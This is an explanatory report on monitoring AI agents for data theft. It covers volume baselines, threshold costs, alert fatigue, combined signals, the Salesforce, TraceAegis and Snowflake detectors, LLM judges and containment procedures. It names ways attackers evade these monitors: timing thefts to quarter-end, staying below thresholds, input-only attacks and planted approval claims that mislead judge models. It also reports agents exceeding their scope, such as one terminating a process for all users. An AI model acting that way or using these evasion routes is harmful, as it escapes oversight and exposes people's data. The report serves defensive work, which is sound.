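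A seasonal comparison checks the surge against the same point in earlier periods. Salesforce expects more activity at the end of each quarter and less at weekends, and notes that some patterns emerge only over months or years. Suppose an agent read between 380 and 430 files on the last day of each of the past four quarters. A total of 410 would then be normal, but 700 would be unusual. However, if the agent's own work needed only 210 files that day, a thief who waited for quarter-end could take another 200 and the total would still be 410. The comparison also needs old logs, and Microsoft's 180-day records cover at most two quarter-ends. If a thief was active during one of them, the baseline includes the stolen files.

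If similar agents show the same rise at the same time, a shared cause such as a model update is likely, but that cause may still be malicious. Several agents could read the same poisoned document, or an attacker could tamper with a prompt or tool before the company installs it on all of them. With tampering, the deployment record would be genuine and every agent's reads would rise together, so investigators should check what the update changed as well as when it happened.

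Another test is whether the agent has read the files before. A contracts agent that suddenly opens 500 personnel files is more suspicious than one that rereads 500 contracts. But new files are common in ordinary work. In the Los Alamos sign-in records, first-time combinations of user and computer were so common that Canale's novelty signals fired 32,000 times a day. The test can also miss a serious theft. Over a year, a support agent may read almost every customer's record, so a thief who used it to copy the whole database would read almost nothing new. Checking only the past 30 days of reads, or checking whether the agent has ever read so many of these records in one day, reduces this risk.

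Sensitivity labels indicate how much harm a breach would do, but they are weak evidence of whether the reads were authorised. A payroll agent reads confidential data every day, and a thief may want files with no label. If the team closes every alert on unlabelled files, it will miss thefts of sensitive documents that nobody has labelled. Labels are therefore better for prioritising alerts than for dismissing them.

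Where the data goes is often the most informative clue. In IT Brew, Jon Baker of AttackIQ advises looking at what happened before and after an attempted access. If an agent reads 1,500 contracts and then writes the same amount of data to an approved archive, it is plausibly doing a migration, but an upload of that size to an unfamiliar server would be alarming.

An attacker can also send stolen data to an approved destination. The attacker may have an account at the same file-sharing service the company uses, so a log that lists only the service's domain would show nothing unusual. Stolen data can leave in an ordinary email or a chat answer, or sit in an internal folder until the alert is closed. A small transfer doesn't rule out theft, because an agent could read 75 megabytes of contracts and send out only a one-page list of prices.

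These tests can still improve precision greatly. Suppose the false-positive rate is 0.1% and the tests together clear 95% of false alerts and 10% of true ones. The company would then get about nine false alerts and 1.6 true ones a year, so precision would rise from 1% to 15%. The benefit would be smaller against an attacker who planned the theft to pass the tests.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

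A lower threshold catches more breaches but causes more false alerts, so the best setting depends on what each error costs. Salesforce points out that a missed breach can cost millions, while investigating a false alert costs relatively little. This difference can justify a low threshold even when most alerts are false.

Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026), in *From Hype to ROI*, calculate the staff cost of alerts from the number of alerts, the share that need a person's attention, the time each takes and the hourly cost of staff. Abnormal AI's survey suggests that a typical investigation takes at least four hours, and four hours cost $400 at an assumed $100 an hour. The table below applies that figure to the company with 500 agents and two breach days a year, counting each breach day as a separate breach. The detection rates are also assumed.

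| Threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Yearly cost of investigations | Total if a missed breach costs $100,000 | Total if it costs $1 million | Total if it costs $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1% | 90% | $731,000 | $751,000 | $931,000 | $1.73 million |
| Medium | 0.1% | 80% | $74,000 | $114,000 | $474,000 | $2.07 million |
| Strict | 0.01% | 60% | $7,800 | $88,000 | $808,000 | $4.01 million |

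The strict threshold is cheapest if a missed breach costs $100,000, the medium one if it costs $1 million, and the loose one if it costs $5 million. An agent that can read the payroll should therefore have a lower threshold than one that can read only public manuals.

A team deciding whether to loosen a threshold should look at the alerts the change would add. If an investigation costs $400 and a missed breach costs $1 million, loosening is worthwhile as long as at least one in 2,500 of the added alerts is a breach. Moving from the strict threshold to the medium one meets that standard, since it adds about 165 alerts, of which one in 410 is a breach. Moving from medium to loose adds about 1,640 more, of which only one in 8,200 is a breach, too few to justify the change.

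Quicker investigations would change which threshold is cheapest. *Detecting Shadow AI* estimates that a false positive takes a few minutes of an analyst's time. At five minutes, or about $8, the loose threshold would be the cheapest even for breaches that cost $1 million. A false positive costs more if the response interrupts an employee or stops an agent's work.

The calculation also assumes that investigators recognise every real breach among the alerts they review. The loose threshold would give them about 7,300 hours of work a year, enough for roughly four full-time staff. If an overworked team dismissed half of the alerts from real breaches, the loose threshold's total cost at $1 million per breach would rise from $931,000 to $1.83 million.

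### Alert fatigue and the risks of exceptions

Investigators who see many false alerts start to check each one less carefully or ignore them, which is known as alert fatigue. In 2000, Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms computer security staff would tolerate, so he turned to studies of power stations, paper mills and ships. These suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. In the example company, even a false-positive rate of 0.01% makes 91% of alerts false. Axelsson thought a high share of false alarms would teach staff to ignore alarms even when there were few enough to investigate them all.

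A data thief could strike at quarter-end, when investigators expect agents to read more files. Axelsson cites similar advice from 1948, that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

AWS says that treating every anomaly as equally urgent also causes alert fatigue. It recommends sending performance problems to automated investigation and unusual behaviour to a person, and escalating security-related anomalies immediately. A spike in access volume could belong in any of these groups, because the cause might be a retry loop, a new prompt or a theft. Some of the tests above therefore have to run automatically before the software can route the alert.

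Teams also reduce false alerts with suppression rules, which silence alerts that meet certain conditions, and allowlists, which exempt named accounts or activities. Salesforce suggests an allowlist as one way to handle predictable spikes from integration accounts. In Canale's simulation, the software identified which rules fired on which accounts during normal activity and silenced those combinations. False alerts fell from 4,310 a day to 62, but the share of attacks detected also fell, from 69% to 60%.

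The tuned rules did much worse on new kinds of attack, detecting 22% of attacks of the types Canale wrote after the tuning, compared with 85% for the types he had written before it. The exceptions may not explain the whole difference, because the rules themselves were designed with the earlier attacks in mind.

If the team silences all alerts from a migration agent, anyone who steals the agent's key can copy files without raising an alert, even after the migration has finished. A narrower exception might let the agent read up to 2.1 million files from the old archive between 6 pm on Friday and 6 am on Monday, as long as it writes only to the new archive. Anything outside those limits would still raise an alert, and the exception would expire automatically on Monday.

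An attacker who can edit the list of exceptions can silence the alerts in advance, so someone other than the agent's operator should approve each change. The software should also log every alert it suppresses so the team can investigate a random sample, such as one in 20, and check whether the exceptions are hiding activity they weren't meant to cover.

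## Combining signals and checking them against the agent's task

An attacker who keeps access volume below the alert threshold may still read fields the agent rarely uses or make slightly more queries than usual. Software can add up these small deviations and raise an alert even when no single measure would trigger one. It can also check whether the agent's steps fit its task, which access counts and query times alone can't show.

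### Why several weak signals can beat one strict threshold

Suppose the software gives an agent three z-scores each day, for rows read, queries made and use of rare fields. Each score averages 0 on normal days and 2 on days with a small theft. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold of 3.09 on a single score flags 0.1% of normal days but catches only 14% of the thefts.

Adding the three scores works better because a theft raises all of them, while random variation usually raises some and lowers others. The total averages 6 on a theft day, three times the average for one score. But if the scores vary independently, the total's standard deviation is only √3 (about 1.7) times that of one score. A threshold of 5.35 on the total still flags 0.1% of normal days, and it catches 65% of thefts.

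The gain shrinks when the scores also rise together on normal days. An agent that makes more queries usually reads more rows, so those two scores largely measure the same thing. If each pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always move together, the total's standard deviation is √(3 + 6ρ).

| Correlation between scores | Thefts caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate | False-positive rate if the team assumes independence |
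|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 1.4% |
| 0.9 | 15% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 14% | 3.7% |

At a correlation of 0.5, a team that assumed independence would get 14 times as many false positives as it expected. Setting the threshold from past daily totals avoids the error, because those totals already reflect the correlation.

Shared causes also undermine a rule that raises an alert only when every signal flags the same day. Suppose each of three signals flags 5% of an agent's normal days. If the signals were independent, all three would flag the same normal day about once in 8,000 days, and a company with 500 agents would get about 23 false alerts a year. If quarter-end reporting and similar surges set off all three on 1% of days, the company would get about 1,850 false alerts a year.

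Alerts on successive steps of one job can also share a cause, in which case they are evidence of only one problem. *MAADBench* (2026), a test of anomaly detection in teams of AI agents, found that a mistake in observing a clue often led to later failures in solving it, calling tools and recording the result.

Signals from different systems are less likely to fail together. The detector in *Detecting Shadow AI* links evidence about the software on a computer, such as the list of running programs, with evidence about the remote service it contacts, such as the record of recent internet lookups. A breach detector could similarly combine a high row count with a missing trigger and an unfamiliar destination for the data. Quarter-end reporting would explain the row count but not the other two signals.

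Equal weights suit signals that are equally informative. Otherwise, the software can weight a signal by its likelihood ratio, which is how often it appears on breach days divided by how often it appears on normal days. A signal that appears on 60% of breach days and 2% of normal days has a ratio of 30. One that appears on 75% of breach days and 25% of normal days has a ratio of 3. If the two are independent, seeing both multiplies the odds of a breach by 90. If the second always appears when the first does, seeing both multiplies the odds by only 30. Few companies have had enough breaches to measure these rates, so most would have to estimate them from staged attacks.

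A total can also hide a large departure in one signal. If a thief raises the row-count score to 5 while the other two scores stay at 0, the total is 5, which is below the threshold of 5.35. A team therefore needs a high threshold for each signal as well as one for the total.

### How Salesforce monitors its customers' agents

Salesforce security data scientists Matt Rittinghouse and Millie Huang described a system that combines signals in this way at the [un]prompted security conference in March 2026. It monitors Agentforce, the platform on which Salesforce and its customers run AI agents. A recording of the talk is on YouTube, according to Handelman, in *[un]prompted 2026*. The fullest written account is *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a third party's summary of the transcript, and the details below come from it unless otherwise cited.

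Each day the system covers 55,000 customer organisations, more than 12,000 active agents and about 1.8 million prompts, and produces fewer than 30 alerts that need investigation. Customers design their own agents, so no fixed set of rules would fit them all. Salesforce can't inspect the prompts, because they are customer data, so it relies on records of what the agents do, such as their tool calls and the data they read.

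The main target is the misuse of an agent's legitimate permissions. A filter that reads only prompts and answers could miss this, because a harmless-looking request can lead the agent to read data it shouldn't.

The software compares each session with separate baselines for the user, the agent and the customer organisation. If a finance manager asks a support agent for 5,000 invoices, the request might be normal for the manager but far outside the agent's normal range. The speakers found that baselines for agents produce fewer false positives than baselines for users, because an agent's job is narrower than a person's. The summary gives no figures for the difference.

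*Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, a page on the same third-party site, says a departure from all three baselines is nearly impossible by chance. That would be true only if the three were close to independent. They all measure the same session, so one large authorised job, such as a first data migration, could depart from all of them at once.

Salesforce kept simple measures. The number of database calls in a session and the share of the available data that the agent reads help reveal bulk copying. To spot interest in sensitive data, the software checks how rarely agents read a field and whether it is marked as personal information. The software updates the history daily, scores each departure from it in standard deviations, and ranks alerts by the combined scores.

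The team also scored the complexity of each query, expecting thieves to write complicated ones. It dropped the score because the agents write the queries, so complexity mostly reflected how a customer had designed its agent. A thief who wants a whole table may also need only a very simple query. The team simplified further by no longer combining data from several log tables, which cut the model's retraining time by two-thirds.

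Huang presented a related proof of concept in May, using more than 30 measures. According to Machine Learning Week's *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (2026), these included query keywords, internet addresses and scores from filters that look for prompt injection and toxic language. The software used k-means clustering, which groups agents with similar behaviour, to find agents that deviated from the rest. A filter can pass on a score without the prompt, so this approach could give the security team some information about content without showing them customers' text.

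New agents cause many false alerts during their first 14 days. The speakers advised teams to label alerts from this warm-up period to limit alert fatigue. *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents* notes that no published study has established the best length for the period. The user and the organisation may already have baselines, which would allow some monitoring of a new agent.

Alerts arrive 12 to 24 hours after the activity, because the software computes baselines overnight and scores sessions in batches. A thief who copies a table in ten minutes would finish long before the alert. Salesforce plans to keep the baselines in fast storage and score sessions as they run, and later to shut down the most extreme sessions automatically.

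A language model turns each alert's scores into a plain-English explanation. The team chose a simple detection method, based on distance from normal, so that the model could explain it faithfully. The team accepted that a more complex method might have been more accurate.

The low number of alerts doesn't show that the system is accurate. The speakers recommended adjusting the measures and settings until simulations produce the desired number of alerts, and any detector can reach a target of 30 a day if its threshold is high enough. All 30 could be false, and hundreds of thefts could score just below the threshold. In March the team was still developing a process to record whether each alert was correct, so the system's precision was unknown. Measuring missed breaches would require staged attacks, which Salesforce was preparing, or a review of sessions that had caused no alert.

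The summary divides 1.8 million prompts by 30 alerts and calls the result, 60,000 to one, a signal-to-noise ratio. This ratio doesn't show how many alerts were real, and prompts are a misleading unit because the average agent receives about 150 a day. If each alert concerned a different agent, the system flagged 30 of 12,000 active agents, or 0.25%, each day. At that rate, a company with 500 agents would get about 456 alerts a year.

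### Attacks that leave the counts unchanged

A planted instruction can change which file an agent opens without changing how many it opens. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much worse a detector performs when it can't read the content of tool calls. The main data set contained 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, based on 80 tasks.

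Zavrak scored each detector by how likely it was to rank a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing would score 50%. A detector that used the tool names, the length of each response and a short code computed from the inputs scored 64%. With the text of the inputs and responses, the same type of detector scored 92%, and a simpler one based on decision trees scored 97.5%.

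Salesforce's measures may still be useful despite the gap. Most attacks in the data altered the text that passed between agent and tool, not the choice of tools, and the detector had no baseline for each agent's access volume. A bulk theft would change the counts much more.

Detection also depended on what the attacker changed. In one test, the detector that scored 92% caught 87% of attacks that altered both inputs and responses, 82% of those that altered only responses, and 37% of those that altered only inputs. A thief who wants a single contract could use an input-only attack, for example by replacing one file path with another.

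Zavrak found that using the same tasks in the training and test data can greatly inflate such scores. The overlap raised the score of the detector without content from 64% to 90%, because the detector had learned which tools went with which task. A company buying a detector would therefore learn more from testing it on tasks that were not in its training data.

### Learning the normal order of tool calls

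*TraceAegis*, from the National University of Singapore and the Chinese technology company Ant Group, checks whether tool calls follow a normal order and whether each step makes sense after the previous ones. A gateway between the agent and its tools logs each call's inputs, outputs and position in the sequence. TraceAegis uses this log and doesn't need the prompts or the agent's reasoning.

One of the test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It fetches a list of accepted symptom terms, gets recommended departments from another tool, and then retrieves a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort may need orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent can retrieve their checklists in either order.

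The software first assigns each tool a level. It starts from the tool's earliest position in any normal run and adjusts the levels until they fit all the runs. Here the symptom list is at level 1, the recommendation at level 2 and the department checklists at level 3. The software then splits each run into shorter sequences that pass through the levels. The patient's visit becomes one sequence that ends in orthopaedics and another that ends in psychiatry. If a later patient needs orthopaedics and cardiology, the run passes as long as each department's sequence has appeared before, even if the two have never appeared together.

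A language model then uses past examples to write a rule for each sequence. If knee pain led to orthopaedics in one run and arm pain did in another, the rule accepts both. The software first checks the order of a new run and flags any sequence that isn't in the past examples. If the order is normal, a language model compares the run's details with the rule, allowing for different wording such as "chest pain" and "chest discomfort".

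The researchers created 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for the hospital agent, and the same numbers for an agent that submits purchase requests at a car manufacturer. Half of the abnormal runs contained an unfamiliar sequence, caused by an improper request or a malicious tool response. The other half followed a familiar sequence but broke its logic, for example by sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

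The table below compares language models that judged the runs directly with the same models working within *TraceAegis*. The shares of normal runs flagged are calculated from the published precision and detection rates, and the tests used equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs.

| Language model and agent | Abnormal runs caught, model alone | Abnormal runs caught, with *TraceAegis* | Normal runs flagged, model alone | Normal runs flagged, with *TraceAegis* |
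|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, hospital | 78% | 96% | 5% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, purchasing | 76% | 93% | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, hospital | 78% | 97% | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, purchasing | 49% | 93% | 2% | 6% |

The learned rules caught many more abnormal runs in every case, but in three of the four they also flagged more normal ones. On live agents, where breaches are rare, the extra false positives could outweigh the gain.

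Which kind of abnormal run was harder to catch depended on the agent. For the purchasing agent, *TraceAegis* found all 150 unfamiliar sequences with each of the five language models tested, but only 64 to 130 of the 150 familiar sequences with the wrong details, depending on the model. For the hospital agent, it caught slightly more familiar sequences than unfamiliar ones with four of the five models. With DeepSeek-V3, for example, it caught 148 familiar sequences and 141 unfamiliar ones. When *TraceAegis* did not split the runs, its precision on the hospital agent with DeepSeek-V3 fell from 97% to 65%, because the rules mixed up visits to unrelated departments.

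The researchers also tested the method at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in software. The method caught 132 of 140 staged anomalies. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a public code repository caused the agent to write its report before checking the findings on running software. The paper gives no false-positive rate for this test.

Both benchmark agents follow fixed workflows, which suit the method. An agent that researches open-ended questions would keep producing new sequences, and each could cause an alert. Zavrak also points out that *TraceAegis* needs labelled examples for every scenario.

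The method is also a poor substitute for a volume baseline. If an agent uses one tool to open 1,500 contracts, the software splits the run into 1,500 copies of a familiar sequence, and all of them pass the order check. Learning can also only add accepted sequences, so if a breach occurs during the learning period, its sequence counts as normal until the team rebuilds the profile without it.

### Asking a language model to judge purpose

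Snowflake, a cloud data company, has built a detector that analyzes an agent's trajectory, the full record of its steps in a task. It looks for agents that exceed their task and for users who direct agents towards harm. In one of the company's examples, a support agent retrieves restricted financial data and includes it in a reply to someone who isn't allowed to see it.

A small language model reads every trajectory and passes those that look potentially dangerous to a larger model. The larger model reviews them with extra context, such as the user's role and the work the user is permitted to do. The small model's judgment triggers this second stage, not a spike in access volume or an off-schedule query. Each stage returns a decision, the evidence, a short reason and a confidence score.

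Snowflake tested the effect of context using about 6,000 sessions from staff whose job is to attack the company's own systems. Over three weeks, the detector initially found potentially risky activity by every one of these users, but it issued no alerts after taking their authorised scope into account. The trial doesn't show whether the detector would have caught a tester who went beyond that scope. Snowflake hasn't published precision or detection rates with and without context.

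In another trial, the detector reviewed about 12,000 trajectories from engineering staff and flagged three people. One alert was correct, because an agent had terminated a process for all users of a shared cloud workspace. The other two were false alarms caused by software development that resembled a network scan. Precision was therefore 33%, but three alerts are too few for a reliable estimate.

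Three reasoning models also independently reviewed every trajectory, including those the detector had judged harmless, and people examined the cases where the models disagreed. This could reveal missed breaches unless all three models made the same mistake. Snowflake doesn't report how many breaches the detector missed. In live use, the detector processes about 18,000 trajectories a day and flags less than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36. Like the Salesforce figure, this shows how much work the alerts create but not how many are correct.

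Li and colleagues' tests of Uber's two-stage detector give a better measure of what the first stage can miss. The first stage settled 41% of tasks without sending them to the second. When the researchers sent every task to the second stage, the share of attacks caught rose from 67% to 81%, so the cheaper first stage had discarded some real attacks. The change also produced two false positives instead of none, and raised the cost by 29% and the average time by 52%.

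Context improved detection in Uber's tests as well. The second stage can read a tool's source code, look up known attack methods and check company policies. The share of attacks caught fell from 67% to 57% without the source code and to 59% without the information on known attacks. Removing the policies made almost no difference, possibly because most of the attacks were clearly harmful even without a policy to check them against.

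A language model that reviews an alert can also repeat the mistake that caused it. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that models reviewing computer logs flagged many harmless activities, often seemingly because of high volume and unusual names. If such a model also flags a volume spike, its verdict may add little new evidence. When the models identified a real attack, their explanations were fairly accurate.

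### How the three designs compare

| | Salesforce | *TraceAegis* | Snowflake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Counts and fields read, linked to the user, agent and organisation | Tool inputs, outputs and order, with normal examples of each workflow | Full trajectories, user roles and authorised scope |
| Main cost | Statistics for every session and a language model to explain alerts | A language model to write rules and check each run with a normal order | A small language model for every trajectory and a larger one for those it flags |
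| Delay | 12 to 24 hours | After the run ends | Not published |
| Privacy | Doesn't inspect prompts | Reads tool content but not prompts | Reads trajectories after removing details such as keys and user identities |
| Basis for explaining an alert | How far each count is from normal | The unfamiliar sequence or the unmet condition | The model's stated reason and evidence |

None of the three has a published cost per session. Uber's detector cost an average of $0.024 per task in tests. At that price, reviewing each of Salesforce's 1.8 million daily prompts separately would cost about $43,000 a day, although reviewing whole sessions would probably cost less. Statistical scores are therefore more practical as a first check at that scale.

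Uber's detector took an average of 18.5 seconds per task, or about 30 seconds when a task went through both stages. But its software collects records from employees' computers only once an hour, so an alert may arrive much later than that. A faster model would make little difference unless the records also arrived sooner.

A supplier that had agreed not to inspect prompts or the content of tool calls could use only one of the three approaches, Salesforce's. Snowflake's redaction removes keys and identities, but a trajectory may still contain the text of a confidential contract. Uber redacts passwords and keys where possible, keeps the records for 13 months, and lets only security staff read them.

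An investigator can check an explanation from Salesforce or *TraceAegis* against the log. If a session triggered the alert by reading 40 times the usual number of records, the investigator can count them. A language model's judgement that an agent exceeded its purpose is harder to verify, because it depends on how the model interpreted the task.

A company can apply counts to every session and order checks to agents with fixed workflows, then use a language model to review the sessions that either method flags. A theft that passes the earlier checks would never reach the language model. Sending it a random sample of unflagged sessions would help measure how many thefts those checks miss. With 18,000 sessions a day, a 1% sample would contain 180. If one unflagged session in 10,000 involved a breach, the sample would include one about every eight weeks. At the $0.029 per task that Uber's full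 review cost, reviewing the sample would cost about $5 a day.

### Language-model judges can read an attacker's text

A language model that judges an agent's trajectory may read the same malicious text that misled the agent. For example, a poisoned document could contain an instruction to copy the customer list and a claim that the security team has approved the transfer. If the judge accepts that claim, it may close the alert.

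Li and colleagues list attempts to influence either stage of their detector as a risk. They use fixed versions of the models and prompts and repeat their tests before any update. This helps catch updates that weaken the detector but may not stop new forms of deception.

The three designs differ in how much an attacker could gain this way. At Salesforce, the language model only explains alerts the statistical method has already raised, so misleading it wouldn't cancel an alert. In *TraceAegis*, an attacker's wording can't make an unfamiliar sequence pass the order check, but it could affect the language model that checks the details. Snowflake's first stage is more exposed, because if the text leads the small model to classify a trajectory as harmless, the larger model never reviews it.

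Some companies sell filters that look for planted instructions, and a team could run one before the judge reads the trajectory. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that these filters wrongly flagged from none to more than 90% of harmless tool outputs. One filter, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30% of the harmless outputs in one set of agent tasks, enough to interrupt 69% of the tasks. A team therefore has to test a filter on its own agents' tool outputs. It also has to check that the filter catches planted instructions, because a filter that never flagged anything would have no false positives.

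A safer design accepts evidence of authorisation only from the company's own records, such as change tickets, and ignores any claim of approval in the trajectory. Regardless of the judge's verdict, the team can also send a person certain alerts, such as those for a run without a trigger or a read above a fixed limit.

Removing tool responses from the judge's input would block one route for an attacker's text, but it would also remove evidence. In Zavrak's main data set, 11% of the attacks changed only the tool responses, and a judge without access to those responses would have little chance of detecting those attacks.

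## From alert to containment

Containment means stopping a suspect agent, for example by revoking its credentials. An alert prevents loss only if containment happens before the agent reads the data the attacker wants.

### The cost of delay

Salesforce's overnight scoring of agents produces an alert after 12 hours at the earliest. In that time, an agent that reads 200 files a minute would read 144,000. A hard cap of 1,000 files would stop it after five minutes. An agent that chose one file at a time would be slower, but a tool that opens many files in one step or a thief's copying program could reach that speed.

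| Time until the agent stops | Files read | Share of a 2,000-file folder | Share of a million-file archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1,000 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 hour | 12,000 | 100% | 1.2% |
| 12 hours | 144,000 | 100% | 14% |
| 15 hours | 180,000 | 100% | 18% |

The agent finishes copying the small folder in ten minutes, so cutting the response time from 12 hours to one would save no files there, but it would save 132,000 in the archive. A team can therefore set a response-time target for each store by working out how long an agent would need to copy it.

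The 15-hour row comes from a survey for Trellix, which sells security products. According to Help Net Security, 600 chief information security officers said it takes about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. All worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees. An independent research agency surveyed them in August and September 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic article *دراسة جديدة* ("New study"). The times were similar in the United Arab Emirates, at 6.1 hours to detect and eight to respond, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE firms lose $2.88m a year to insider security incidents* (2026).

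The survey covers all kinds of insider incidents. On average, employees and other trusted users caused 43% of incidents through carelessness and 29% through deliberate abuse, while AI or other autonomous systems caused 28%. The published results don't give separate times for AI agents. The times are the security chiefs' own estimates, and the eight hours may include cleanup after the access has ended. The table's 180,000 files are therefore an example of what could be lost during such a delay, not an estimate of the typical loss.

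### The order of the response

Responders first look for an authorised cause, such as an approved migration. Software can look up a change ticket in seconds, but the agent's owner may take half an hour to answer a message. In that time, an agent reading 200 files a minute would read 6,000. If the data store slowed it to two files a minute during the check, it would read 60. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rate limits to disrupt malicious activity and rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

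If the team finds no authorised cause, the next steps are to preserve evidence, revoke access and warn other systems. AWS publishes a sequence that software can carry out within minutes of an alert:

1. Copy the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations to separate storage.
2. Attach a policy that denies every request to the agent's role, the AWS identity that holds its permissions. The role itself stays in place for investigators to examine.
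3. Send a quarantine notice to the workflows that depend on the agent.

AWS lists stopping the agent's process without revoking its credentials as a common mistake, because the agent can restart with the same identity and permissions. A scheduler might restart it at the next run. Stopping the process also doesn't stop someone who is using a stolen key.

The software copies the agent's memory before revoking its access because evidence may exist only there. If an attacker planted an instruction on a web page and then deleted it, the agent's memory may hold the only remaining record. However, the agent keeps its access until the copy is finished. A fast agent could read another 400 files during a two-minute copy, which is another reason to slow it first. The software could also revoke access after a deadline, such as 30 seconds, even if the copy is incomplete.

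Revocation has to cover every credential the agent holds. A policy on an AWS role doesn't block a separate password for an outside database. Microsoft's sign-in rules for agents can only allow or refuse new tokens, so an existing token may keep working until it expires unless the data store checks for revoked tokens. If that token had an hour left, a fast agent could read another 12,000 files.

The quarantine notice activates circuit breakers in the dependent workflows. This software stops calling the quarantined agent and switches to a safe fallback. The notice also warns that the agent's earlier output may be wrong. In one of the government agencies' examples, other agents come to trust a procurement agent, and an attacker who compromises one of its tools can alter contracts and approve payments. Revoking the procurement agent's access would prevent further approvals, but other agents may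 already have acted on the false ones.

A full investigation can wait until the agent is contained, and often has to, since just over half of Abnormal AI's respondents needed at least four hours to resolve an anomaly. Investigators must identify how the breach happened because each route requires a different repair. Replacing a stolen key locks out the thief, but it doesn't stop the agent from rereading a poisoned document. If the agent has long-term memory, the document's planted instruction may have been saved there too, so the team may need to restore an earlier version of the agent. Misuse by an employee calls for changes to that person's access, and overreach by the agent calls for narrower permissions.

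AWS recommends that more than one person approve an agent's return to service, so that nobody under pressure to resume work can restore it alone. The team can bring the agent back with a low cap on reads and no permission to export data, then restore the rest of its access as they become more confident in the repair.

### Matching the response to the evidence

Most alerts are false, so few justify the whole sequence. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, suggests three levels of response. Staff review low-priority alerts at a scheduled time. A higher-priority alert halts the agent until a person has assessed it. A catastrophic malfunction or compromise may require terminating the agent and switching to a fallback. Microsoft's sign-in service also sorts agents into low, medium and high risk, and a Microsoft-managed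 policy automatically blocks the high-risk ones.

A z-score is a poor basis for choosing between these levels, since the legitimate month-end day in the earlier 14-day example scored higher than the theft. The estimated chance of a breach, p, is more useful. If a response costs C when the alert is false and prevents a loss of L when it is true, it is worthwhile when:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

The table below assumes that acting in time prevents a $1 million loss. The costs of a slowdown and a shutdown are also assumptions.

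| Response | Cost if the alert is false | Lowest chance of a breach that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Note for scheduled review | Almost nothing | Any |
| Call to staff | $400 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Slowdown | $2,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Shutdown of an agent that works alone | $50,000 | 1 in 21 |
| Shutdown of an agent that others depend on | $2 million | 2 in 3 |

In the company with 500 agents, a false-positive rate of 1% meant that an alert had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a breach, which justifies a call but not slowing the agent down. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the chance was about 1 in 100, enough to justify slowing it down. Tests for an authorised cause raised the chance to 15%, which would justify shutting down an agent that works alone but not one that others depend on.

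The calculation assumes that every response is equally able to prevent the loss, which overstates the value of a call. If an agent can copy its whole store in ten minutes, staff who answer after 30 minutes are too late. For such an agent, the software should call staff and slow the agent down at the same time, even if this interrupts some legitimate work. An alert may also fail to page anyone, as happened in this year's breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. IMDA recommends refusing an agent's action by default when the human supervisor can't be reached.

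*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes Google's plan to respond to alerts with checks before resorting to a shutdown. A person who triggers an alert might have to explain the request, touch a physical security key or get a manager's approval for a bulk export. Agents can't complete most of these checks, so the checks have to go to people. In the paper's example, a sales agent tries to open a confidential strategy document. The user who prompted it must confirm that the request was intentional, then get approval from the team that owns the document.

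Asking the user to confirm could expose a planted instruction, because the user would know they never asked for the document. It wouldn't stop a dishonest user, so the second approval matters. If the answers show that the alert was false, the software can relax the restrictions, but only the security team can lift some of them, and it may first interview the user and their manager. Valente and Zalewski present a design and report no measurements of how well it works.

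Software can also tighten restrictions as anomalies accumulate. *AgentCap* (2026) gives each agent a trust score between 0 and 1, starting at 0.8. Each anomaly cuts the score by 30%, so three in a row lower it to 0.56, 0.39 and 0.27. The agent loses permission to write data after the second anomaly, and after the third it loses all its permissions and runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment. Across the 23 settings tested, the number of anomalies that led to isolation ranged from one to ten.

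Each normal result closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so an agent needs 79 normal results to recover from one anomaly, and an attacker who made one suspicious request in every 80 would never lose any permissions. The penalties also protect against sabotage better than theft, because an agent loses write access before read access. A team worried about theft should restrict bulk reading first.

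### Stopping an agent that others depend on

Some legitimate surges happen when people need the agent most. Suppose a hospital agent collects patients' records for emergency doctors, and two other agents use its summaries to check prescriptions and assign beds. After a train crash, 80 patients arrive in two hours and the agent reads ten times its usual number of records. Measured against a volume baseline, this looks like theft. An automatic shutdown would leave doctors without allergy and medication histories and halt the prescription checks.

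Ignoring the alert would also be risky, because a thief could be using the same agent to copy the patient database. A partial restriction would reduce both dangers. The agent could still open the records of patients registered in the emergency department, one at a time, but it couldn't search the whole database or export anything. The crash victims' doctors would see no difference, while a thief could reach only a small part of the data.

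The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call this kind of partial service graceful degradation. Engineers have to build it in advance, because they can't safely redesign an agent's permissions during an emergency. The hospital also needs a way to keep working if it has to shut the agent down completely. IMDA warns that staff may forget how to do critical tasks by hand once agents take them over. AWS recommends testing containment every quarter, and the hospital could use those tests to practise the manual procedure too.

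An attacker could also exploit automatic shutdowns. Someone who can't steal the hospital's data might still plant a document that makes the agent read files in bulk, so that the monitoring software shuts the agent down. One defence is to let software restrict a critical agent automatically but require a person to approve a full shutdown.

### Fixed limits and learned baselines

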